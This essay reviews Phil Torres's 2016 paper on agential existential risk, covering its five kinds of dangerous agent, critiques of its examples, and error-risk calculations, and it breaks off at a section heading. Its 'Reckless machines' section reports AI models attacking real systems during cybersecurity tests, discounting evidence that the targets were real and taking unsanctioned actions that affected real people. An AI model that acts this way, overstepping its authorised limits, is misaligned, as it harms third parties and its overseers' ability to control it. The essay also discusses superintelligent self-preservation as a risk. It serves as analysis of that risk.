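# Phil Torres's "Agential Risks: A Comprehensive Introduction" (2016)

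## Why Torres turned from dangerous technologies to the people who might use them

*Agential Risks*, by Phil Torres (who now publishes as Émile P. Torres), is a seventeen-page paper about who might end humanity. It appeared in August 2016 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an electronic journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where Torres was an affiliate scholar. The paper belongs to the study of existential risk, the danger of an event that ends humanity or permanently and severely reduces its quality of life. Torres claimed that researchers in this field had examined dangerous technologies closely but had almost entirely neglected the agents, human or machine, that might use them. Torres therefore proposed a new subfield, "agential riskology", and began it by listing five kinds of agent and forecasting that several of them would become more dangerous.

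IEET (2016) announced the paper with an analogy to a person held at gunpoint. That person could learn something by examining the gun, such as how powerful it is and how fast the bullets leave the barrel, but would also want to know who was holding it, how unstable he was and what might make him shoot.

### The field Torres wanted to correct

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined the field's central term fourteen years earlier, in the same journal, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

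Bostrom arranged the ways the world might end suddenly mostly by technology: self-replicating machines, nuclear weapons, an engineered disease, a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans). He mentioned people only in passing, as "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" or as "suicidal regimes or terrorists", and did not ask which of them might use these technologies or why.

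Most of these dangerous technologies are dual-use. The term first described things with both civilian and military uses, but scholars now apply it to any technology that can serve good or bad ends. A centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. Torres saw dual-use technologies becoming more powerful, and some of them becoming easier for small groups and individuals to obtain. The second trend matters more for the paper's argument because wider access increases the number of people who could do great harm.

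The cosmologist Martin Rees (2003) had already drawn attention to these people in *Our final hour*. He called one chapter "Post-2000 Threats: Terror and Error" and the next "Perpetrators and Palliatives". He used "terror" for catastrophes that people intend and "error" for those they cause by mistake. In the prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reprints, Rees expected the new threats to come less from governments, even rogue ones, than from individuals and small groups. He imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", where one person's irrationality or mistake would be enough to kill everyone. Turney (2003), reviewing the book for the *Independent* in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, reported that Rees had bet $1,000 that a release of engineered pathogens, whether deliberate or accidental, would kill a million people by 2020.

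### From four kinds of agent to five

In February 2016, Torres took up the pairing in a post on the institute's website, *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres, 2016). Torres credited Rees with the distinction between error and terror and pointed out that it makes sense only where there is an agent to err or to intend. Torres complained that Bostrom's 2002 paper contained several taxonomies of risk but none of agents, and listed four kinds of agent that might want to kill off the species or permanently disable civilization: artificial intelligence, suicidal people with a grudge against humanity, ecoterrorists, and religious groups who believe that the world must end in order to be saved.

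Torres left states off that list because a state such as North Korea, like al-Qaeda, wants its own side to survive a conflict. Such actors might cause a global disaster, but they would be unlikely to try to cause an existential one. Torres did allow that a North Korean takeover of the world might come close.

By August, Torres had added rogue states as a fifth kind of dangerous agent. The August paper repeats that states are generally not suicidal, but Torres had by then split Bostrom's definition of catastrophe into two kinds, the death of everyone and permanent deprivation. A lasting world tyranny fits the second. Torres therefore extended the list because of a wider reading of "catastrophe", without new evidence about how governments behave.

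In February Torres wrote that tools do not cause global disasters unless agents wield them, and added in brackets that there were perhaps one or two exceptions. The August version states the rule without that qualification.

### Agents, tools and two imaginary worlds

In the August paper, an agent is anything able to decide for itself what to do, whatever it is made of, and a tool is any technology that could serve an agent's purposes. A superintelligence therefore counts as an agent, while a narrower AI system remains a tool. Torres reasoned that a tool cannot destroy the world without an agent, just as somebody has to launch a missile, and called the complete pair an "agent-tool coupling". Assessing the danger to humanity therefore requires studying both agents and tools, but the field had studied only tools.

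Torres applied this reasoning only to the misuse and abuse of dual-use technologies, not to natural hazards such as asteroids or by-products of industry such as climate change. The boundary is a little rough, because Torres grouped disasters from physics experiments with climate change but treated an amateur biologist's accident as an agent's error, even though people run physics experiments too.

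Torres uses a thought experiment to argue for studying both dangerous technologies and the people who might use them. World X has many technologies that could annihilate a species, but its inhabitants are peaceable, compassionate and almost never resort to violence. World Y has only one such technology, and its inhabitants are warlike. An observer who knew about both the technologies and the inhabitants would expect Y to destroy itself first, whereas one who counted only the technologies would call X more dangerous.

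The example succeeds as a point of logic, since one pair of worlds is enough to show that ranking worlds by their weapons can put the safer one last. But it gets its force from populations that differ as much as possible, and Earth has one human population, in which nearly everybody resembles the people of X on this question and a very few do not. A thought experiment can't establish how few they are or how much their number changes over time. There is also some doubt about whether X is safe. Torres called it extremely safe once the agents are considered, then remarked in the next paragraph that error might be its most likely route to catastrophe. Compassion is a weak protection against accidents, and a world full of species-ending devices offers many chances for them.

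If a share *p* of people would use a species-ending technology on purpose, and a random sample of *n* people have access to it, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a hundred million. If a thousand people have access, the chance is about one in a hundred thousand. If a hundred million do, it is about 63 percent, and halving either *p* or *n* lowers it to about 39 percent. In these cases the arithmetic supports Torres, since the agents matter just as much as the spread of the tools. But if all eight billion people had access, about eighty would be willing, and a programme that halved that number would leave forty, so the chance would still be practically 100 percent. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong that responds to Torres's article, also argues that once enough people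 hold the technology, only their number matters, not their exact motives.

None of this establishes whether the technologies or the agents are easier to change. Bostrom had observed that self-replicating nanotechnology could be hard to regulate because making it would require neither rare materials nor large, conspicuous factories, which is a reason to look to the agents. But the strategies IEET mentioned for agents are ambitious, ranging from "moral bioenhancement", the use of biology to make people behave better, to space colonization. In February, Torres made the more practical suggestion that each kind of agent might need its own preventive measures. That is plausible, but it depends on being able to recognize the agents beforehand.

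### Had no scholar studied the agents?

Torres claimed novelty for the work more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, Torres wrote that "no scholar has yet explored the other half" of the coupling. In the body of the paper, Torres changed this to "almost no one" and acknowledged superintelligence as the exception. By December, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) claimed only that there was "surprisingly little discussion" of the question within existential risk studies.

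The abstract's version is wrong. Rees had named perpetrators in a chapter heading in 2003, and Torres knew his work. He had credited Rees in February but did not cite him in August. An even closer precedent was *Catastrophic nuclear terrorism* (Ackerman and Potter, 2008), which examined terrorists' motivations and capabilities. It appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Torres's reference list includes that volume's introduction and its chapter on AI.

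Torres cited *The Future of Violence* (2015), in which the legal writers Wittes and Blum argue that biotechnology, robotics and computer networks are giving individuals a power to harm that only states used to have. The book overlaps with Torres's paper on the spread of access to these technologies, but much less on attackers' motives. Wittes and Blum mainly asked how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere", and a reviewer in American University's *Book Review* considered their discussion of the state's changing role their most valuable contribution. The book's remedies are surveillance, liability rules and regulation, which apply to attackers whatever their motives.

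The most serious difficulty for the claim is that terrorism researchers had already been studying the agents with data. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) compared lone actors and small autonomous cells with formal terrorist organizations in their pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. START, the University of Maryland terrorism research consortium that holds the data, reports 458 cases between 1990 and 2011, with lone actors making up 14 percent of the perpetrators. Groups with a collective religious ideology accounted for 56 percent of the formal organizations' cases, while the religious share among lone actors and cells was between 14 and 18 percent. Lone actors tended to have narrower and more private motives, and their plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent, though a slightly larger proportion ended in an actual attack (51 percent against 42).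 *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), a report for the Naval Postgraduate School, was devoted to identifying such adversaries.

Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors seem to fit their ambitions to their capabilities. If so, the modest scale of past plots is a poor guide to what the same sort of person would try with far stronger tools, which was Torres's worry. But the threat that Ackerman and Pinson were prepared to call genuine was "mass disruption", which is far short of extinction, and somebody who wants to disrupt a society need not want to end the species.

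Torres's paper was new in a narrower sense. Rees, Wittes and Blum, and the terrorism researchers asked who might carry out a terrible attack, while Torres asked who would want to leave no survivors, or survivors with no future worth having, and sorted the candidates by that test. Torres and the existential risk researcher SJ Beard make roughly this case in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024). They grant that concern with the agents is older than the field, citing the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 discussion of dangerous doctrines under the heading of "risks from philosophy". They say that the field then lost sight of this concern and that Torres was the first to bring it back. Oddly, they date serious scholarship on the question only from 2017, a year after the paper.

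### Extinction, stagnation and the posthuman standard

Torres named the two halves of the definition of existential risk. An extinction risk would kill everyone, while a stagnation risk is survivable but irreversible. Torres illustrated the second with the life opportunities of present-day North Koreans or of people in the Paleolithic. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Torres, posting as philosophytorres, wondered whether "population risks" and "quality risks" might be better names, but was not sure that they meant the same thing. The distinction is useful because people seeking each outcome would have different motives. A person who wants everyone dead must accept dying too, while a person who wants to bring down industrial civilization may hope to survive its collapse.

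Stagnation is hard to recognize. The definition refers to a severe reduction in the quality of life, which suggests a fall from where people are now. Torres also used a standard from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. By this standard, both kinds of catastrophe are losses because they stop humanity from reaching a "posthuman" state, in which at least one core capacity exceeds its natural limits. Bostrom had used the same idea in his 2002 classification, which defined a "crunch" as any outcome in which human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity.

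The two standards can give different results. If a prosperous, free society permanently decided against enhancing its members, nobody's quality of life would have fallen, but the outcome would meet Bostrom's description of a crunch. The choice of standard matters for a typology of agents because it determines who is included. Torres wrote that anyone aiming at stagnation would be acting on an ideology "incompatible with our species reaching a posthuman state", and many peaceful people hold views that might fit that description.

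In 2016 Torres still measured catastrophe by the transhumanists' standard, but later turned against it. Beard and Torres describe the field's "first wave" as based on transhumanism and a form of utilitarianism that counts the creation of more happy people as a gain. They object that few people share those values, and that most would find a field built on them absurd. They place themselves in a later wave, whose members concentrate on avoiding present dangers and on how vulnerable societies are to them, and pay less attention to what humanity might become. They also trace the neglect of agents, which Torres had set out to correct in 2016, to transhumanism. Bostrom's 2002 paper focused on technology, they write, "unsurprisingly, given transhumanism's obsession with technology".

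## Who would press a doomsday button: the five kinds of agent

To work out who might destroy humanity on purpose, Torres imagined a future in which every person on Earth can reach a "doomsday button" that causes an existential catastrophe when pressed. Nobody would need money, training or accomplices to cause one, so people would differ only in whether they wanted to. Torres expected fewer kinds of agent to want this than readers might suspect.

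### Suicidal and omnicidal

An agent aiming at extinction would at least have to be both suicidal, since it would die with everyone else, and omnicidal, meaning that it wanted every other human to die. Torres called this combination "true omnicide".

These conditions exclude most of the actors governments worry about, including North Korea and al-Qaeda, whose wish to survive had already kept them off the February list. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots give up their lives so that their group can survive. In the December essay, Torres added that dismantling global society would have hindered the Irish Republican Army's goal of reclaiming Northern Ireland. A rational North Korean regime would likewise avoid an all-out nuclear exchange, because a nuclear winter could ruin harvests and weaken its control of territory. In a forum post, philosophytorres wrote that most historical groups wanted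 to defeat the enemy without destroying themselves or making the environment unlivable. As far as Torres knew, even the Khmer Rouge, which killed well over a million Cambodians, was not suicidal.

The conditions are looser for an agent who wants to cause stagnation, which means crippling civilization permanently. Such an agent may be suicidal, omnicidal or neither, but not both, and might not intend to hurt anyone.

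Someone who wants everyone else dead but hopes to live is omnicidal but not suicidal, so Torres's definitions place that person under stagnation. This is a gap in the scheme, because if the plan worked, the species would end when the sole survivor died. Deliberate extinction therefore doesn't require a wish to die. The omnicidal condition alone excludes nearly all states and political terrorists, since they want somebody left to govern, liberate or represent.

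Torres then listed five kinds of agent that might cause a catastrophe on purpose. The table gives the main example of each.

| Kind of agent | Extinction | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A machine that turns human bodies into paperclips | A machine that keeps everyone in a stupor of pleasure |
| Idiosyncratic actors | The two Columbine school shooters | Marvin Heemeyer, who bulldozed buildings in his town |
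| Ecoterrorists | James Lee, a gunman who wanted people to stop having children | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" |
| Religious terrorists | No past group; perhaps a future one | Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State |
| Rogue states | None | A permanent North Korean world government |

### Superintelligence

Torres agreed with many experts that superintelligence was the greatest long-term threat to human survival. The 2016 paper includes all superintelligences in its list of agents; only later versions of the list narrow the category to "value-misaligned" machines. A superintelligence might be malevolent because its programmers intended it to be, which would make them dangerous agents too. It might also become malevolent through a programming mistake or while rewriting its own code.

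Torres thought a superintelligence was more likely to cause human extinction through indifference than through malice. Torres took intelligence to be the ability to acquire the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are, so any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Bostrom called this claim the "orthogonality thesis". A superintelligence could want to purify the Earth on God's behalf, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Whatever it wants, it will probably find resources useful, and human bodies are a resource. Torres quoted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

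The orthogonality thesis implies only that a dangerous goal is possible. The claim that extinction is likely also depends on "instrumental convergence", an idea Torres took from other writers. This is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

Even a kind-sounding goal could do harm. A machine told to eliminate human sadness might eliminate humans, and one that associated smiling with happiness might use electrodes to fix people's faces in a smile. If it stimulated the brain's pleasure centres instead, people might survive but be too paralysed by pleasure to live meaningful lives. Torres described the difficulty as building a machine that does what people mean and not merely what they say.

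Speed would make a superintelligence harder to resist. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would experience a year of thought in about 31 seconds. A machine with a different cognitive structure might also have thoughts that no human could have, just as a chipmunk cannot form the concept of a stock market. Torres applied the rule about agents and tools here too, so a superintelligence would be dangerous only with a suitable technology, but it could press an existing doomsday button or create its own.

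The first kind of agent on the list, a machine, does not fit the two conditions. It could outlive humanity, and Torres named self-preservation as one of the intermediate goals it would probably have. The paperclip maker also does not want anyone to die. It may foresee the deaths and proceed because they do not matter to it. Such deaths would hardly be an accident, but they would not be terror in the sense of wanting the catastrophe. The conditions make sense only as a test for human beings, and the relevant question for a machine is whether people could survive while it pursued its goal.

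### Idiosyncratic actors

The second kind is people or groups with private motives for destroying humanity or civilization. Torres's example of people with a motive for extinction is Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who in 1999 killed twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado and injured 21 others. They had hoped to match the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. If their largest bombs had not failed, all 488 students in the cafeteria might have died.

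Torres asked what would have happened if the two had extended their hatred from their schoolmates to the whole world and had access to a doomsday button, and answered that they "would have pushed it". But this assumes the motive that is in doubt. Many people who want to kill their schoolmates may have no wish to kill strangers on another continent. Torres suggested that the deeper motive was revenge on bullies, citing a study that linked over 66 percent of premeditated school shootings to bullying. If so, the attackers had particular enemies, and it is less obvious that their hatred would extend to all humanity. Harris's diary, in which he wrote of wanting to kill mankind, is much better evidence, but Torres did not use it in August.

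The example for stagnation is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had fought his town over zoning for years and owed several thousand dollars in fines. In June 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through one building after another for more than two hours while police followed on foot. When the machine got stuck in a basement, he shot himself. Nobody else died, and some sympathetic residents said he had taken care not to hurt anyone.

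Heemeyer is weak support for any one of Torres's categories because he fits several so easily. In February, Torres used him to illustrate the mindset of people with "a death wish for humanity". By August, Heemeyer was an example of someone who might wreck civilization without intending to kill. The facts fit either reading, and Torres conceded in a note that luck may explain the lack of victims, since Heemeyer had fired at fuel tanks, which could have killed bystanders. Heemeyer also believed that God had given him the task, so Torres might have classed him with religious terrorists instead.

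Torres found this kind especially worrying because it probably has the most potential members. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) reach a similar view from population size alone, arguing that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. They are somewhat reassured that one person can do much less than a group, and that members of a group usually have to share a motive. Far fewer ideologies can persuade several people to end the world together than there are private reasons for one person to want it. The thought experiment gives one person the means to end the world, so it makes lone individuals look more dangerous than they are while no doomsday button exists.

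Torres hoped that advances in psychology, "brain-decoder technologies" or surveillance might one day identify people at risk of this kind of violence. That would be very difficult because such people are so rare. Suppose one person in ten million would press the button, or 800 people worldwide, and a test detects 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would find 792 of the 800, but it would also flag about 80 million harmless people, roughly 100,000 for each person it correctly identified.

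### Ecoterrorists

The third kind is the radical environmentalist, whose reasoning Torres illustrated with a comparison. If scientists found that the American cockroach had halved the world's wild vertebrate population and started a mass extinction, people would want to exterminate it. Humanity is the species responsible, and a radical environmentalist might conclude that it should be exterminated for the same reason. Such a person would probably accept biocentrism, the view that humans have no more intrinsic value than any other creature.

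The comparison uses a statistic that Torres misread. In 2014 the conservation organization WWF reported that its Living Planet Index had fallen 52 percent between 1970 and 2010, and Torres wrote that the total population of wild vertebrates "really did halve in forty years". The index averages the proportional changes in many monitored animal populations, so it does not measure the change in the total number of animals. For example, if one population stays at a million and another falls from 100 to 23, the geometric mean of the proportions remaining, √(1 × 0.23), is about 0.48. That is a decline of 52 percent, although only 77 of the 1,000,100 animals have gone. The mistake matters little to the argument about motives, since an ecoterrorist could misread the figure in the same way.

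Torres acknowledged that most environmental movements have been peaceful. Even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members think the planet would be better off without people, rejects violence and coercion. Torres's exception is James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in September 2010, armed with a gun and explosives. He demanded programmes about how to "reverse human civilization" and wanted people to stop having children. Police snipers killed him after several hours.

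Torres says Lee would "probably" have pressed a button that made every human being sterile. This verdict is more cautious than the one on Columbine, and better, because sterility was close to what Lee had demanded. But the example undermines the two conditions, that the agent be suicidal and omnicidal. A person could cause human extinction by sterilizing everyone, without dying early or wishing any living person dead.

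Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs through the American mail for years, wanted to end civilization, not the human species. He called for a revolution against the "economic and technological basis of the present society", which might be violent or peaceful, sudden or spread over decades. Torres thought he would probably have pressed a button that would end civilization. This verdict requires the least guesswork of them all, because Kaczynski had published a political programme with the same aim. In December, Torres argued from the difference between the two sorts of radical that knowing a person's aim could help the authorities predict which technologies that person would seek. Someone like Kaczynski, for example, would probably avoid a weapon that consumed the natural world.

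Kallenborn and Ackerman supply cases that support the category better than Lee does. The Gaia Liberation Front, a radical group, called humankind an "alien species" to be expunged from the planet. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola answered a version of the button question, saying that he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing it meant that "millions of people would die". He thus declared himself suicidal, but killing millions is far from killing everyone. Members of another group, RISE, planned to kill nearly everybody and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Because they meant to survive, Torres's conditions exclude their plan from deliberate extinction, even though so small a group of survivors might easily die out.

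### Religious terrorists and the dispute over Aum Shinrikyo

Political terrorists need the world to survive if they are to achieve their goals, but Torres argued that some religious terrorists do not, because the afterlife matters more to them. The most worrying are apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that they are taking part in the end of the world. This category is disputed, and Meggitt (2020), in *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, sees good grounds for abandoning the term.

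Torres distinguished groups that had advocated "something along the lines of omnicide" from groups that had chosen mass suicide. The second category includes Heaven's Gate, a Californian sect whose members believed that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that a spacecraft was following the comet Hale-Bopp. In March 1997, 39 of them killed themselves to board the spacecraft, seeking to leave the world rather than destroy it. Torres also put a Ugandan sect, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, in the second category, despite reporting that it had slaughtered 778 people, which would make the deaths murders rather than suicides.

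The Islamic State is one of the two main examples of omnicidal groups. According to Torres, the group believed that its fighters would defeat "Roman" (Western) forces at the Syrian town of Dabiq, that a third of the victorious army would take Constantinople, and that Jesus would return before God judged the unbelievers. The prophecy is extremely violent, but its believers expect to win the war and live on after it. In February, Torres placed the group both among those who care about their group's survival and among those who want to obliterate civilization. In December, Torres counted it among the terrorists who would not press the button, because using weapons of total destruction would interfere with its vision of Muslim control of the Middle East. The December reading is more convincing, since a group that wants to rule territory needs people to govern.

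The other main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara that combined Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing twelve people and injuring thousands. Torres described this as an attempt to "knock over the first domino of the apocalypse". The sect expected a third world war that only people with "great karma" and those under its protection would survive.

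Torres took that account from the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer but left out Asahara's prediction that the survivors would "create a new and transcendent human world" (Juergensmeyer 2000, *Terror in the Mind of God*). Juergensmeyer went to Tokyo less than a year after the attack and interviewed two of the sect's officials, some volunteers in its bookshop and a former member whom he called Takeshi Nakamura. Nakamura had longed to be one of the survivors who would build a better world. When he heard about the gas, he thought Armageddon had begun. He and his colleagues suspected that the Japanese government had attacked its own people to hide that America had secretly captured the government.

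These interviews are good evidence of what ordinary members hoped for but much weaker evidence of why the leaders attacked, because none of the people Juergensmeyer spoke to had planned the attack. Nakamura had joined in January 1995 and had worked in the Tokyo office for only a few days when it happened. He later offered three guesses about Asahara's motives, all more worldly than a wish to end the human race. Asahara may have wanted to rule Japan "like a king", may have felt trapped by police investigations and wanted to go out "with a bang", or may have wanted to look like a saviour by making his own prophecy come true.

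Other sources support a more destructive reading. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara declared in April 1990 that mass destruction was needed to purify the world and punish wrongdoers. Radicalisation Research reports that the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton saw Aum as part of a wider pattern of attempts to inflict annihilation on the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that the sect used terror to incite an apocalyptic war, but add that Asahara expected to emerge from it as a new Christ. The timeline is consistent with this, since it says the sect's teaching also changed in April 1990, from salvation for everyone to salvation for a few. The scholar of religion Ian Reader (2012) describes a movement that wanted to radically transform the world to eradicate its materialist culture.

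The two readings are compatible if Aum's leaders wanted enormous numbers of people to die and their own followers to inherit what remained. They would then have wanted to destroy civilization without being omnicidal in Torres's sense. Torres came close to admitting this, conceding that no notable group has combined suicide with omnicide and asking whether civilization could have recovered from the war that Aum wanted.

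Torres replied that the ingredients of an omnicidal ideology already exist. Aum's doctrine offers some support for this. As Juergensmeyer explains, Asahara taught that killing people caught in an evil social system could be a favour to them, because an early death would spare them further bad karma and let their souls rise. A leader who decided that the whole world, including his own followers, was caught in such a system would have a religious reason to kill everyone. As far as anyone knows, Asahara stopped well short of that.

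For stagnation, Torres extended the category of "religious terrorists" far beyond apocalyptic groups. It includes al-Qaeda, which Torres had just used as an example of a group that would not cause extinction, because al-Qaeda wants to impose Islamic law on the whole world. It also includes Islamists who reject violence and American "dominionists", Christians who believe God commands them to govern society by biblical law. Torres acknowledged that nobody classifies the dominionists as terrorists, so their inclusion is hard to justify. They belong, if anywhere, with the would-be world governments in the last category.

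### Rogue states

Torres includes rogue states, the fifth kind, only because they could cause stagnation. If North Korea became a world government and kept absolute control until the Earth was no longer habitable, Torres would count the result as an existential catastrophe. The same could happen if a benevolent world government grew out of the United Nations or the European Union and a demagogue later took it over.

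The claim about rogue states is weaker than the others on the list. A tyrant who conquers the world wants power, and the permanent loss to humanity comes from how long that power lasts, not from a single act like pressing a button. Scholars also disagree about whether world tyranny is an existential risk, so Kallenborn and Ackerman treat it separately. They note that including it greatly increases the number of possible perpetrators. Hitler and Stalin would then probably qualify, as would any terrorist leader or erratic billionaire who hoped to rule the world. Anyone who counts only extinction can drop rogue states from the list and keep the rest.

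### The defence of rare cases

The human part of the typology is based on a few people and groups, none of whom had anything like a doomsday button. Torres anticipated the complaint that such examples are "too anecdotal to be scientifically useful", and replied that when single individuals can destroy the world, the statistically anomalous cases are the ones to study.

This is a good reason to study such people, but it doesn't make the verdicts about them more reliable. The claim that Lee would have pressed the button is a prediction about circumstances nobody has ever faced, based on one afternoon's violence and some written demands. More useful evidence would include people who said similar things and never attacked anyone, since only a comparison with them could show which signs distinguish people who are dangerous from those who just make wild remarks.

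Relying on rare cases can also be harmful. Reader writes in *Globally Aum* that Aum's attack persuaded security agencies, particularly in the United States, that future terrorism would be chemical, religious and apocalyptic. Specialists now debate whether that expectation led the United States to underestimate more conventional attacks before 11 September 2001.

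## Accidents, and the forecast that the threat will grow

Torres used the term "agential error" for catastrophic mistakes, and thought that far more agents could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would ever want one. An accident requires only access to the technology, while a deliberate attack also requires a rare motive.

The main example in the August paper is amateur biology. Torres imagined perhaps hundreds of millions of the 9.3 billion people expected by 2050 handling microbes at home with almost no oversight. Professionals in regulated laboratories already make mistakes. Torres wrote that a laboratory error in the 1970s may have led to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that a US government laboratory had accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous bird flu.

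These cases show that trained people have accidents, but not that such accidents could end civilization. Torres noted that the bird flu strain had killed 386 people since 2003, but that is the total for the strain, not the number killed by the accident. The swine flu pandemic, which has a suspected link to an accident, was far more serious, but humanity recovered from it. An accident would be existential only if the tool were much more destructive and every later attempt to contain the damage failed.

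Some of the accidents Torres had in mind would begin with malice. A doomsday cult might accidentally release its weapon while still preparing for the chosen day. A rogue state hoping to dominate the world with nuclear missiles would have to guess how many it could fire without causing a nuclear winter that killed everyone. Torres thought such uncertainty could make it easy for "non-existential terror to slide into existential error".

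Because of accidents, even actors who would not press a doomsday button could threaten humanity. Al-Qaeda and North Korea want to survive, but this protects humanity only if they judge the effects of their weapons correctly. Torres concluded that the main danger from states and terrorists was that they might press a "catastrophe button", meant to do great but limited harm.

### Five hundred people and a 1 percent chance

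In December, Torres illustrated the risk of error with a calculation. Suppose that Earth has 10 billion people and only 500 of them can reach a doomsday button. If each has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by mistake in a given decade, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3 percent.

Deliberate attack would be a much smaller danger in this world. If one person in a hundred million would press the button on purpose, and the 500 were a random sample of humanity, the chance that any of them was willing would be about one in 200,000.

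The result is sensitive to both of Torres's numbers:

| People with access | Chance of a mistake per person per decade | Chance of catastrophe per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 99.3% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 4.9% |

The risk depends roughly on the number of people with access multiplied by each person's chance of making a mistake. In Torres's example, the product is five expected mistakes per decade, so at least one is very likely. Limiting access to 50 people helps, but if nothing else changed, the chance of catastrophe over a century would again be 99.3 percent.

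Torres gave no source for the 1 percent, and the calculation also assumes that the mistakes are independent. If all 500 people relied on one warning system and the same false alarm would mislead them all, the chance of catastrophe could be as low as 1 percent. The calculation also treats the rate as known and fixed. If the true rate were equally likely to be 2 percent or practically zero, the average would still be 1 percent, but the chance of catastrophe would be only about 50 percent. People might also become more careful after near misses, such as the instrument failures that Torres says nearly caused nuclear war.

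Safeguards could lower the risk much further. If the 500 people worked in 250 pairs, and the button responded only when both members of a pair made the mistake in the same decade, the chance for each pair would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total risk would fall to about 2.5 percent. The calculation is a warning against letting many people have a doomsday button without safeguards. It doesn't estimate any present danger, because no such button exists.

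### Would a superintelligence make fewer mistakes?

Torres argued that even a friendly superintelligence might destroy humanity by accident, because there is no strong connection between intelligence and avoiding errors. Torres called this the "orthogonality thesis of fallibility" and inferred it from the example of humans. Humans have the most developed neocortex of any animal, yet they, and not their less intelligent relatives, caused climate change and biodiversity loss. They also added many existential risks to the few improbable ones that nature had posed.

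The inference from human history is weak because it does not separate how often an agent makes mistakes from how much damage those mistakes do. Chimpanzees have not changed the climate, but they lack the technology to do so, which doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes. The argument also defines mistakes too broadly. Torres counted climate change as one because nobody intended it, but many people who burn fossil fuels know the consequences and have little reason to stop unless others do. Climate change is therefore partly a failure to cooperate, a problem that a single superintelligence might not have. Torres had also excluded climate change from agential risk earlier in the paper.

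In the December essay, Torres cited contrary evidence from studies in which people with higher general intelligence had fewer accidents, and suggested that cognitive enhancement might reduce the danger of error. Comparing people with one another is a fairer test than comparing humans with other animals, because people's powers are more similar.

Intelligence could make an agent more dangerous even if it prevents some mistakes. Suppose a machine makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision as a person but makes a thousand times as many life-or-death decisions. It would make a hundred times as many dangerous mistakes. Torres's worry about superintelligence depends only on the weaker claim that an agent's power can grow faster than its reliability.

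### Reckless machines

Some recent incidents involving AI systems are hard to classify as either error or terror. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

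Anthropic found two recurring faults. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic called "biased reasoning", and they would do harm when pursuing a task too narrowly, which it called "recklessness". It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Later experiments made this explanation less convincing. Researchers reran the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous.

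The finding about concealment covers only those four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

A reckless agent does not mean to cause a catastrophe, but it has reason to see the risk and carries on, so its conduct is not simply an accident. Criminal law often treats recklessness as a separate state of mind for this reason. The rogue state in Torres's paper that guesses how many missiles it can safely fire is also reckless, though Torres classed its miscalculation as error.

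The difference affects prevention, because better equipment might stop a careless biologist's accident, but an agent that knowingly gambles needs firm limits on what it may attempt. In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

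None of these incidents came anywhere near an existential catastrophe, and the models had instructions to carry out attacks as part of the tests. But the incidents are relevant to Torres's claim about intelligence and error. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models, and suspected that changes in training were the cause. If so, a machine's reliability depends on its training as well as its intelligence, which supports a modest version of Torres's thesis.

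### Environmental stress and the war in Syria

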